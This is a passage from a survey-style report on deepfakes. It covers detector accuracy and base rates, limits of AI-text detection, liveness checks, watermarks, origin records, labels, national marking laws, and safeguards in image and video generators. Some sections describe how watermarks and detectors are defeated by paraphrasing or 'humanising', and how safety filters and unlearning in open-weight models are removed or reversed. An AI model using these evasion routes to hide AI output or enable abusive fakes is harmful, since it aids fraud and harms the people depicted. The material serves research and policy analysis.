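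**Editing.** Many real-world fakes alter only part of the original. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, open-source video detectors did worse when only some of the faces in a video were fake, or when someone had altered an object or the background but not the faces. Retraining the detectors on part of the dataset didn't solve either problem. Background music, which people who make deepfakes commonly add, was a serious weakness for audio detectors. Captions printed across a picture also lowered accuracy.

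A forger who has access to a detector can try different versions of a fake until one passes. Commercial tools with limited access therefore have some advantage over open-source ones, though a criminal may be able to buy access. Chandra and colleagues restrict access to their collection partly because someone could use it to develop fakes that detectors miss.

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a detector that reached an AUC of around 0.99 on controlled collections but about 0.80 on deepfakes gathered from the internet. The survey warns that such figures are approximate because researchers prepare and divide their data differently.

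### When fakes are rare

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose that 1 item in 100 is fake, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real items. Out of 1,000 items, the results would be:

| | Flagged as fake | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Real | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

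Only 9 of the 108 flagged items, or about 8%, are fake. The detector still works as well as it did in the laboratory. If half the items had been fake, as in many tests, 90% of the flags would have been correct.

Reducing false positives helps much more here than catching the last few fakes. If the detector caught all ten fakes but still flagged 10% of the real items, only 9% of the items it flagged would be fake. If it still caught nine but flagged only 1% of the real items, about 48% of flagged items would be fake.

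The detector in the table could still help decide what a person should look at first. A reviewer would check 108 items instead of 1,000 and find nine of the ten fakes. The same detector would do a lot of damage if a website used it to delete posts automatically.

### AI-written text

In 2023, it seemed quite possible that software would soon be unable to recognise AI-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) argued that even the best possible detector must get weaker as AI text becomes more like human text.

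The argument uses a measure called total variation distance, or TV. Suppose a detector labels every possible text "AI" or "human". TV is the largest gap any such detector could achieve between the share of AI texts and the share of human texts it labels "AI". It is 0 if people and the model write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

A detector is just such a sorting rule. The share of AI texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. Applying this limit at every threshold gives a ceiling on the AUC:

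AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.5, no detector can have an AUC above 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, the maximum is about 0.6, which is close to guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues also found some evidence that more advanced models have a smaller TV, though they acknowledge that TV is hard to estimate from a limited number of texts.

The main reply, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023), came a few weeks later. It accepts the formula but points out that TV grows with the amount of text. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one after a single toss. After 100 tosses, calling the coin biased if it has landed heads at least 55 times will be right about 84% of the time. In the same way, many sentences from one source can reveal that a model wrote them even if each sentence looks human. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text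 Detection* (2023), a survey that covers both sides, adds that paraphrasing can still make detection difficult.

Both arguments can be right. The reply holds for an essay or an account with hundreds of posts, but it is little help with a two-line text message from an unknown number.

Recent results suggest that models, as people ordinarily use them, still write very differently from humans. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 collections. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a simple prompt, each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one.

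Sadasivan and colleagues' reasoning implies that the total variation distance between the human and AI texts in these collections is at least about 0.97. Their theorem still holds, but their warning about models that write just like people doesn't yet apply to ordinary AI prose.

General-purpose models have quickly become good at identifying who wrote a text. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time.

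An employee of Pangram's developer co-wrote the paper, although its main finding, that general-purpose models have caught up with Pangram, does not favor the company. A bigger limitation for judging scam detection is that the documents averaged 751 words, many times longer than a typical scam text. The false-positive figures also cover only English.

Text that mixes human and AI writing is harder to judge. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the prose, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's part in 81% of cases. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as AI writing. In one collection, the lightest AI edits changed only about 2% of the words, and many people would still call the result human writing.

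Rewriting can also disguise text written entirely by AI. When Sadasivan and colleagues had another model paraphrase AI text several times, the share that one of OpenAI's detectors caught fell from 100% to 60%, and the wording got only slightly worse. That detector is old, but *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports a similar problem with Pangram. Most of its high scores for AI-labelled text disappeared after software had "humanised" the text.

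Training a model on a particular author's work might be another way to make its prose look human. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) reports that GPTZero, another commercial detector, rated such text as more human than Pangram did. The comparison included only 30 such texts, so it is weak evidence of how often the method would work.

### False accusations

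A false positive can lead to a student losing a degree or a writer losing a prize. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Desai and colleagues recount that *Granta*, the magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The writer was later cleared of misconduct.

The best way to measure false accusations is to use texts from before ChatGPT existed. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on old university applications, and both very rarely labeled these essays "AI". But both tools also have a "mixed" label for text they consider partly AI-written. Counting this label too made false positives much more common for Pangram but only somewhat more common for GPTZero. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when its less confident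 verdicts were also included. A university that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating could therefore accuse many more innocent applicants than the tools' reputation suggests.

Small tests can't rule out a worrying error rate. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both tools correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts. With only 200 human texts, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.5%, or 150 false accusations per 10,000 honest essays. Desai and colleagues' much larger test gives Pangram an upper limit of about 3 per 10,000.

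If that larger test is a good guide, a flag on a long English text is far more likely to be correct than in the table above. If 1 text in 100 were AI-generated, and a detector caught 97% of those and wrongly flagged 3 in 10,000 human texts, about 97% of the texts it flagged would be AI-generated.

However, the leading tools don't always agree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used GPTZero to check 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. The tools disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI-written and GPTZero labelled human. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so the comparison doesn't show which tool was wrong. Still, checking with a second tool could clear a fair number of the people whom one tool accuses.

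### Live video calls

On a live call, detection software can prompt the person to perform an action. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, built an identity check that has the user hold still and then follow random instructions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face. A video made in advance can't follow these instructions. A live face swap copies the movements of the person behind it, so it can follow them, but unusual poses may produce visible errors.

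Six volunteers took part in 108 sessions. In 36 they appeared as themselves, and in 72 they used one of two face-swap tools to impersonate someone else. The detector's AUC was 0.88 while they held still and 0.99 while they made the instructed movements. This result is encouraging because the detector's developers had not trained it on output from either tool.

Asking people to turn their head seemed to help detection, while asking them to smile or make other expressions made no clear difference. One of the deepfake tools was harder to detect when people covered part of their face than when they sat still, possibly because that tool was set up to cope with hands in front of the face. Firc and colleagues conclude that developers should keep retesting their instructions against current tools.

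The fakes were also a little slower. Real users typically took 3.1 seconds to complete an instruction, compared with 3.6 and 4.0 seconds for the two face-swap tools. A faster computer might shrink that gap, and a bad connection could make a real user look suspicious.

The complete system let through 2 of the 72 impostors and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine users, or 11%. If 1 session in 100 were an attack, about 8% of the people it rejected would be impostors, the same as in the earlier example. These rates are very rough because the test used only six volunteers, all from one broad ethnic group.

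Another approach needs no instructions. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes software that tracks where each person in a two-person call is looking. It was 82.5% accurate on two live deepfake methods. According to the paper, the software could mistake people with a squint, or with social differences that affect eye contact, for deepfakes.

Random instructions might have exposed the fake meeting at Arup, because the criminals had apparently prepared it in advance. A suspicious employee can test a caller without software by asking them to turn sideways, but passing the test will be weaker evidence that the caller is real as live face swaps improve.

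### Banks and other users

Banks have a strong reason to use detectors, because many let customers open an account with a selfie. In October 2025, the Hong Kong government announced that several banks in a supervised testing programme would use AI to attack their own systems and strengthen them against deepfake fraud. A year later, one participant, Ping An Digital Bank, reported in a press release that its selfie check had detected deepfakes with more than 96% accuracy (LiveNews.co.nz, *Ping An Digital Bank Completes HKMA's Second GenA.I. Sandbox Cohort*, 2026).

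The 96% is hard to interpret because the press release doesn't give the number of selfies, the share that were fake or the false positive rate. Figures for the technology's supplier, OneConnect, give some idea of how rare attacks are. According to Qianlong's promotional article *OneConnect and Ping An Digital Bank Complete Sandbox Test* (2026, in Chinese), financial companies in mainland China have used OneConnect's system more than 90 million times, and it has blocked over 20,000 attacks.

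That is about one blocked attack in every 4,500 checks. At that rate, a system that wrongly rejected 1% of genuine customers would turn away about 45 of them for each attack it stopped. A system that approved everybody would be more than 99.9% accurate. The real rate of attacks may be higher, since the company can't count those it missed. A bank can tolerate some false alarms if it offers the customers it wrongly rejects another way to prove who they are, such as visiting a branch.

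*Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) names Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop as firms that are also adding continuous fraud checks to ordinary conversations. A check that runs throughout a call has more material to analyse than a check of one selfie, but it also has more chances to raise a false alarm. A buyer should therefore ask how many genuine calls the product would flag in a normal week, and what staff should do when it flags a call.

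## Can watermarks, origin records and labels show what is real?

Detection software judges a file by its contents. Watermarks, origin records and logs rely on information that someone adds or stores when the file is made, so they work only if the file's maker takes part. A valid mark is usually good evidence of where a file came from, but you can infer very little from a missing one, because a real photograph from an older phone and a fake from a generator that doesn't add marks both lack one.

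### Watermarks in images

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Google uses to mark its AI-generated pictures. By October 2025 it had marked over ten billion images and video frames. One neural network, the encoder, changes the pixels of a finished picture very slightly. A second, the decoder, later scores a picture without access to the original. If the score is above a threshold, the picture counts as marked.

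Google trained the encoder and decoder together. The decoder learned to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, while Google limited how much the encoder could visibly change a picture. During training, software also made everyday changes to the pictures, such as cropping and compression, so that the decoder would still find the mark afterwards. Gowal and colleagues test the system against 30 basic changes of this kind.

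The watermark can carry a short message, such as which customer's model made the picture. A version that Google offers to partners fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. A longer message or a tougher mark requires bigger changes to the picture, which people are more likely to notice. To check that people couldn't see the mark, the team compared marked and unmarked copies side by side and aimed to do little better than guessing which was which.

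Gowal and colleagues compare their system with others at a threshold that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 unmarked pictures. At that threshold, a website that scanned a million unmarked pictures would flag about 1,000, so a large platform would want a stricter threshold. Their system did best on both picture quality and robustness, though they were testing their own product.

### Watermarks in text

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a simple text watermark in 2023. Before each choice, their method uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and the rest, then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. The list changes at every step, so readers don't notice a pattern. Someone who writes without the key will use green tokens only as often as chance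 predicts.

To check a text, the key's owner works out the lists again and counts the green tokens. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the formula for the test:

z = (G − γm) / √(mγ(1 − γ))

Here m is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The score z is how many standard deviations G is above the number expected by chance.

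Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the nudge raises the share of green tokens to 65%. A text of 200 tokens would then have 130 green ones instead of the expected 100. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is 30 / 7.1 = 4.2. The same nudge gives very different results for shorter and longer texts:

| Tokens | Green tokens | Expected by chance | z | Unmarked texts that would score as high |
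|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 | 20 | 1.9 | about 1 in 25 |
| 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.2 | about 1 in 75,000 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 500 | 9.5 | practically none |

The European Union's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) exempts very short text from watermarking. It asks for a mark in free-form text of more than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), but says the mark may be less reliable there than in very long text. Watermarks are therefore a better defence against a fake news article than against a typical scam text message, such as a fake delivery notice, which is usually too short for them to be of much use.

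*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains that a stronger nudge makes the mark easier to find but the writing worse. Newer methods are designed to avoid this trade-off. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method used in its Claude models, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words would do equally well, a model normally picks one at random. With the watermark, the key and the last few words determine the choice instead. The watermark doesn't add any words that the model would otherwise have ruled out, and Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on quality.

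The watermark can be added only where the model has more than one reasonable way to continue the text. "2 + 2 =" has only one sensible continuation, so the answer can't carry the mark. Computer code carries less of the mark than most prose for the same reason, and a human text that Claude has only proofread may carry too little to detect. A positive result means that Claude probably helped with the text at some point, possibly just by translating it. The test can't show whether another company's model wrote the text, because that company would have a different key.

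Ordinary recipients can't yet run this check. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's text detector is in private preview for some businesses and for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. The EU code allows such limits on text detectors because a weak result could mislead people.

Outsiders also have difficulty confirming that a company marks its text at all. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested Claude without the watermark key by designing prompts that could reveal a bias in its word choice. A published test found nothing in ten attempts on a model that Anthropic says it marks, although the same test worked on a small model that Desyatirikov had marked himself. A redesigned test did find a bias, but he considered the result inconclusive because the model had refused 44% of the requests and the refusals weren't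 spread evenly. Anthropic later began to mark two models that he had used as unmarked comparisons, and one of them then developed a bias of the same size, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation. Still, regulators will need access to companies' detectors to check compliance.

### Is an unbreakable watermark possible?

People can remove a watermark from a fake, or add a forged one to a real picture so that it appears to come from an AI tool. Forgery gets less attention but could be just as harmful, since it would let someone discredit a genuine photograph.

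Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that no watermark can resist every attempt at removal if two assumptions hold. They call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. The assumptions are:

- **The attacker can judge quality.** Given a prompt and a response, the attacker can tell how good the response is, at least up to the level of the model that wrote it.
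- **The attacker can make small random changes.** These changes have a reasonable chance of keeping the quality, and enough of them can lead from one good response to any of a wide range of others.

The proof depends on the number of good responses. Only a small share of them can carry the mark, because otherwise the detector would often flag unmarked work by mistake. An attacker who can move freely among good responses will therefore end up at an unmarked one. The attacker doesn't need the key and doesn't have to keep the original meaning. A student who wants to cheat, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade.

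The first assumption seems safe, because judging a text is usually easier than writing it. The second is harder to check. It fails when a prompt has a single right answer, but such an answer leaves no room for a watermark. Zhang and colleagues also tested their attack on three text watermarks. For the green-list method, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse. The researchers expect attacks to get easier as models improve.

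According to the theorem, removal is possible, but that leaves open how many people will try it. Zhang and colleagues themselves think that weak watermarks, which survive copying and modest edits, can make misinformation and cheating harder and help developers keep AI output out of their training data. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make attacks on their system as difficult as they can. Most people who share AI pictures aren't trying to hide anything, so a mark that survives ordinary reposting would identify many of those pictures.

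Fraudsters and blackmailers have a reason to attack watermarks, but they can more easily run an open-weight model that doesn't add one. A developer can build a watermark into an open-weight model, but nobody can make the people who download it keep the watermark. Watermarks will therefore probably be much more useful for identifying harmless AI content than criminal content.

### Origin records

An origin record is a signed note attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and the public name for its records is Content Credentials. Suppose a press photographer uses a camera that supports the standard:

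1. The camera takes the picture and writes down details such as the time and the device.
2. It calculates a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the picture.
3. It signs the details and the hash with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the camera's maker.
4. The photographer crops the picture in an editing program, which notes the change, calculates a new hash and adds a second signed record that refers to the first.
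5. A newspaper's software checks the signatures and hashes, and shows the history.

AI tools can use the same standard to record that they made a file. Anthropic attaches such a record to image files that Claude produces, and says the record contains nothing that identifies the user.

The signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It can't show that the scene was genuine, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake on a screen. The signature is also reliable only if the signing keys and the cameras are secure. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer found a flaw that let the camera sign a picture it had not taken.

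The record's greatest weakness is that it is stored alongside the picture and easily gets lost. Gowal and colleagues note that metadata often disappears by accident, and Anthropic lists screenshots, re-saving and format conversion among the causes. Many websites also strip metadata from uploads. The picture still looks the same, but viewers lose the signer's name, the edit history and any statement that AI was involved. If a real war photograph and a fake have both lost their records, viewers can't use that information to tell them apart.

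A watermark can partly fix this if it links to a copy of the record stored elsewhere. The EU code calls for both methods for pictures, sound and video, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. But it only encourages platforms to keep the metadata.

Origin records suit honest people who expect to be doubted, such as journalists, people making insurance claims or witnesses to a crime. The records become more useful as more cameras sign their pictures. If nearly all new cameras did so, a missing record would start to look suspicious, but most photographs today don't have one.

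### Logs of AI output

A provider can store its system's output instead of marking it. It keeps each text, or a numerical summary of the text's meaning, and later compares suspect texts with the stored ones. A close match suggests that the system wrote the text. Krishna, Song and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a database of 15 million AI texts. They detected 80% to 97% of the AI texts that software had paraphrased, while wrongly matching 1% of human texts.

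Real services produce far more than 15 million texts, and Gowal and colleagues point out that false matches increase with the size of the database. If an innocent text had a one-in-a-billion chance of resembling any given stored text, a database of ten billion would produce about ten false matches for it. The researchers suggest deleting old entries and combining logs with a watermark. A picture would then count as Google's only if it carried the right watermark and matched a stored entry, which makes forgery much harder.

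A complete log would put privacy at risk. It would include the letters to doctors, complaints about employers and drafts of divorce papers that people write with chatbots, and a thief or a government could search it. Even a summary of the log might let someone who already had a document confirm that its author had used a chatbot.

Under the EU code, logs are optional and aren't enough without other marks. A provider that keeps logs may store only outputs for this purpose, must delete them once they have served it, and must give users control over what it records. These rules are sensible for privacy, but they presumably give criminals the same control.

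### Do warnings and labels help viewers?

The 2026 report's evidence on labels is the rise in accuracy from 10.7% to 21.6% in the experiment by Lewis, Vu and colleagues, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a test of warning labels on AI-generated videos. More than 1,000 UK residents watched clips of the actor Tom Cruise, and some first read a warning that they would see five more, "at least one of which is a deepfake video". No video carried a label, so they had to work out for themselves which one was the deepfake.

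The 21.6% is the share of participants who picked the one deepfake and no other video. According to *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, 39.3% of those who picked a single video chose correctly. If both figures are right, about 45% of participants picked more than one video, and all of them count as wrong even if the deepfake was among their choices. Someone who picked one video at random would be right 20% of the time, so the people who picked only one did about twice as well as chance.

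The 10.7% isn't directly comparable either, because participants who got no warning were asked a different question. They were no more likely to report anything unusual than people who had seen only real videos. The experiment is good evidence that people don't notice a well-made deepfake when nobody mentions the possibility, but it can't show what happens when a platform labels the fake itself "AI-generated".

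Other general warnings have done little to help people spot deepfakes. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), warning people about typical flaws in deepfakes did not significantly change how well they recognised the fakes, though it seemed to make them more confident. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) reports that people who received help caught more of the fake faces but also mistook more of the real ones for fakes, so their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

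A label on a specific item saves viewers from guessing whether it is fake, but they may still believe what they saw. In three experiments that Clark and Lewandowsky published in 2026, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some read beforehand that this particular video was fake. The warning reduced the video's influence, but many participants who believed the warning still used the confession when judging whether the person was guilty. A label is clearly better than nothing for the victim of a defamatory fake, but it may not restore their reputation.

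Labels can also make people doubt true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. The label "false" had an effect about three times as large. Participants apparently took the "AI-generated" label as a judgement of accuracy, although it is only meant to indicate how a headline was produced.

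Labels might make viewers trust unlabelled content more, because they assume a platform would have labelled a fake, or less, because the labels remind them that fakes are everywhere. In the experiment with 100 people, labelled AI videos made some participants doubt later videos made by humans. That experiment measured doubt soon after viewing, so it is unclear whether months of seeing labels on a social network would have the same effect.

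### How often do platforms label AI content?

Labels can't do much if social networks rarely apply them. In October 2025, the publication Indicator posted just over 500 AI-generated pictures and videos on large social networks and found that the networks labelled only about 30% of them. Some of the unlabelled items were made with AI tools owned by the same companies as the networks.

In the same month, the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. The file contained an origin record marking it as AI-generated. Only YouTube gave viewers any of this information, and they had to open the video's description to find it. The platforms could have used the record to label the video, without better detection.

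Both audits predate the EU's marking duty, and platforms may have improved since. The audits also checked only for missing labels, not wrong ones. In 2024, Meta put "Made with AI" on real photographs because the photographers had used an editing tool with an AI feature, sometimes just to remove a speck. After complaints, it changed the wording to "AI info". To measure both kinds of mistake, auditors would also need to post real pictures, including lightly edited ones.

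### Dismissing real recordings as fake

As people learn about deepfakes, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the "liar's dividend".

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, in a study with that title. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read the politician's claim that the story was fake. The claim won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but did little when they had seen a video. The experiments took place before today's video generators became popular, though, and people may now find the excuse more believable. The drop in listeners' trust in real speech that Müller and Choong measured between 2021 and 2026 supports this possibility.

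Lawyers have already suggested in court that recordings used as evidence might be fake. In a California lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the car's self-driving features were genuine, saying that Musk, as a famous person, was often the subject of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge called this reasoning "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to answer questions under oath about the recordings. In one of the first trials over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, a defence lawyer also suggested that video evidence might be fake, but the jury convicted the client.

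Prosecutors can make the mistake too. In 2021, officials in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals, including a video that appeared to show one of them vaping. They later dropped that claim because they couldn't prove the video was fake.

In September 2025, a California judge threw out a housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video of a witness. Such cases make it more plausible when a liar in a later trial claims that real evidence is fake.

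These are individual cases, and nobody has counted how often either problem arises. They suggest that judges have so far been reluctant to accept an unsupported claim that evidence is fake. But the other side may still have to pay an expert to answer the claim, which a poorer litigant might not be able to afford.

A committee that drafts evidence rules for US federal courts has considered a draft rule for alleged deepfakes. A party who alleges that a recording is a deepfake would first have to present some evidence of fabrication. Only then would the other side have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. In 2025 the committee kept the draft in reserve instead of proposing it, partly because courts had seen few such disputes.

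A signed origin record would help an honest party here, especially if the original file is still on the phone or camera. A missing record shouldn't count against a recording while most devices don't create them.

### Marking rules in the EU, China, India and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that machines can read, as far as this is technically feasible. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, an official guide to the code, the duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to older ones from 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (A separate ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on the same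 day in December.)

A second duty requires people who use AI professionally to tell their audience when they publish a deepfake, with lighter rules for art and satire. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The duty doesn't apply to private individuals who post a deepfake for fun.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190. They promise to mark pictures, sound and video in two ways, with signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and plain text in one way. They must also offer free detectors, although companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users. Software that recognises unmarked AI content is optional because the experts who wrote the code didn't consider the technology mature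 enough.

The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *EU AI Act Commission confirms transparency code of practice as adequate*, reports that the Commission has approved the code and finished its guidelines. *EU Mandatory Marking of AI Content Takes Effect Today* (Ifeng, 2026, in Chinese) notes that the EU is still drafting common technical standards, so some companies don't yet know exactly which format to use. The article also lists exemptions for tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the content, and for systems that the law authorises for detecting or preventing crime.

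The other three sets of rules differ mainly in who has to act and whether text counts:

| Place | Hidden mark | Visible label | Text included? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI providers | Professional users, for deepfakes and some text | Yes | August 2026 |
| China | AI providers, in metadata | AI providers and platforms | Yes | September 2025 |
| India | Providers of AI tools, where feasible | Providers of AI tools and large platforms | No | February 2026 |
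| California | AI providers with over a million monthly users | Providers must offer it as an option | No | August 2026 |

China's rules give platforms the most work. A platform has to check the metadata of each upload and label the item as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such. If the metadata doesn't but the user admits to using AI, the platform labels the item as possibly AI-generated. If the platform itself finds signs of AI, it labels the item as "suspected". Users can ask a provider for output without a visible label, but they are then responsible for labelling it, and the provider has to keep a record of the request for at least six months.

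India requires large social networks to ask users whether an upload is synthetic and to check the answer with technical tools. An earlier draft of the rules would have made labels cover at least 10% of a picture, but the government dropped that figure after industry objected and now asks only for a prominent label.

These laws can punish a company that fails to mark its output, but they can do little about an anonymous criminal with an open-weight model. Their effect on ordinary content will depend largely on whether marks survive an upload. California's law addresses this by requiring large platforms, from January 2027, to show users the origin data they find in a file and by barring them from knowingly stripping it. From January 2028, it also requires makers of new cameras and phones to let buyers sign what they record.

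## What stops harmful fakes from being made and spread?

Marking rules mostly constrain companies that want to obey the law. To stop people who mean harm, companies and authorities have to make fakes harder to create, harder to spread or less useful. Pressure on AI developers and websites has reduced some kinds of misuse, although some of it has moved elsewhere. The most dependable precautions against fraud don't involve AI.

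### Safeguards in AI tools

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, block certain words and names, scan pictures before users see them, and close accounts. OpenAI did much of this when it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and also removed sexual pictures from the training data. Researchers still got the model to produce some sexual content, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that anyone had used it to make intimate images of particular people on a large scale.

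Running a model on company servers does not protect against harmful fakes if the company sets loose rules, as Grok showed, but it does leave records. According to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, police have arrested several people for making child abuse material with Grok, some of them after X reported them.

These safeguards work better against sexual images than against fraud. Software can recognise a nude from the picture alone, but a message asking a customer to confirm a payment looks much the same whether a bank or a criminal wrote it. A provider could limit its most capable tools to customers whose identity it has checked, but this would shut out honest people who want to stay anonymous.

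Makers of voice-cloning tools can check that the speaker consents to being cloned. The tool displays a random sentence, the speaker reads it aloud, and software compares the voice with the recording to be cloned. A fraudster who has only a clip from social media can't easily pass. But when Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tried six voice-cloning products in 2025, four had no technical means of ensuring the speaker had consented, and asking users to tick a box confirming consent won't stop someone who already plans to commit fraud.

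### Removing sexual images from training data

Bengio and colleagues describe filtering training data as an emerging and effective way to make intimate deepfakes harder to produce. A model trained on few images of nude bodies is bad at generating them, and users can't switch off this limitation the way they can a separate filter.

The best real-world evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Stability AI trained the first on barely filtered web images, filtered out adult content for the second, and apparently included it again for the third, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues searched the model-sharing website Civitai for sexual images and for user-made sexual versions of each generation.

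| Generation | Search results for sexual pictures | Versions tagged as sexual | Sexual versions per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | more than 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (filtered) | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | at least 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

Filtering directly accounts for only part of the large fall in the second row, because people hardly used Stable Diffusion 2 for anything. Judging by the last column, users made about 76,000 non-sexual versions of the first generation and only about 930 of the second. Sexual versions therefore became 200 times rarer, but other versions also became 80 times rarer.

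The filtering itself was one reason people abandoned the model. Kamachee and colleagues quote Reddit users who said people left because it couldn't make sexual images, but also acknowledge that changes in the model's design may have played a part. The filtering evidently worked, but users could go back to the older model, and Stability AI had a commercial reason to give them what they wanted next time.

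A developer's statement that it filtered its training data isn't enough to rely on. Alibaba says in a single sentence, without details, that it filtered all the training data for its video model Wan 2.1, yet Wan is the open-weight model people use most to make sexual videos.

### Why open-weight release weakens most safeguards

Someone who downloads a model can delete its safety filter. With Stable Diffusion, this took a small change to the code. The developer also has no practical way to recall the model or enforce its licence.

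Only safeguards built into a model's parameters remain after someone downloads it. Developers can filter the training data or use "unlearning", further training that suppresses an ability the model already has. Users can reverse either with more training, and most unlearning methods are fragile. Kamachee and colleagues cite a newer one that withstood up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images. But one skilled person can retrain the model and share it with everyone else, so these safeguards mainly delay misuse.

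To find out which video models people use for sexual content, Kamachee and colleagues studied ten open-weight model families, each including a model with more than 10,000 downloads in a month. They counted search results for each family on six Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives what Civitai removes. They divided each family's share of the sexual results by its share of the other results, so a ratio above 1 means people use that family disproportionately for sexual content.

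| Model family | Reddit posts | Shared models | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Kamachee and colleagues say people use all four video models disproportionately for sexual content. The evidence supports this well for Wan, but HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each exceed 1 on only one of three measures. Even Wan's position on Civitai mostly reflects its popularity, since it accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the rest. The counts also cover all sexual content, including content depicting invented people or consenting performers, because search results don't show who consented.

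The developers of these ten families published little about preventing abuse. Five had licences that forbade non-consensual intimate imagery, but such terms take little effort to write and are nearly impossible to enforce. Only the developer of Cosmos described testing for sexual content in any detail. None reported testing what its model could do after further training, although retrained versions are a major source of the abuse. Because so little was published, Kamachee and colleagues couldn't link particular safeguards to particular levels of misuse in video models, so their argument that company choices shape misuse rests mostly on the history of image generators.

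Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are worthwhile, despite the common objection that people already have unsafe ones. One study of online piracy they cite found that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find free copies. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with few technical skills, so having to make a little extra effort may put them off.

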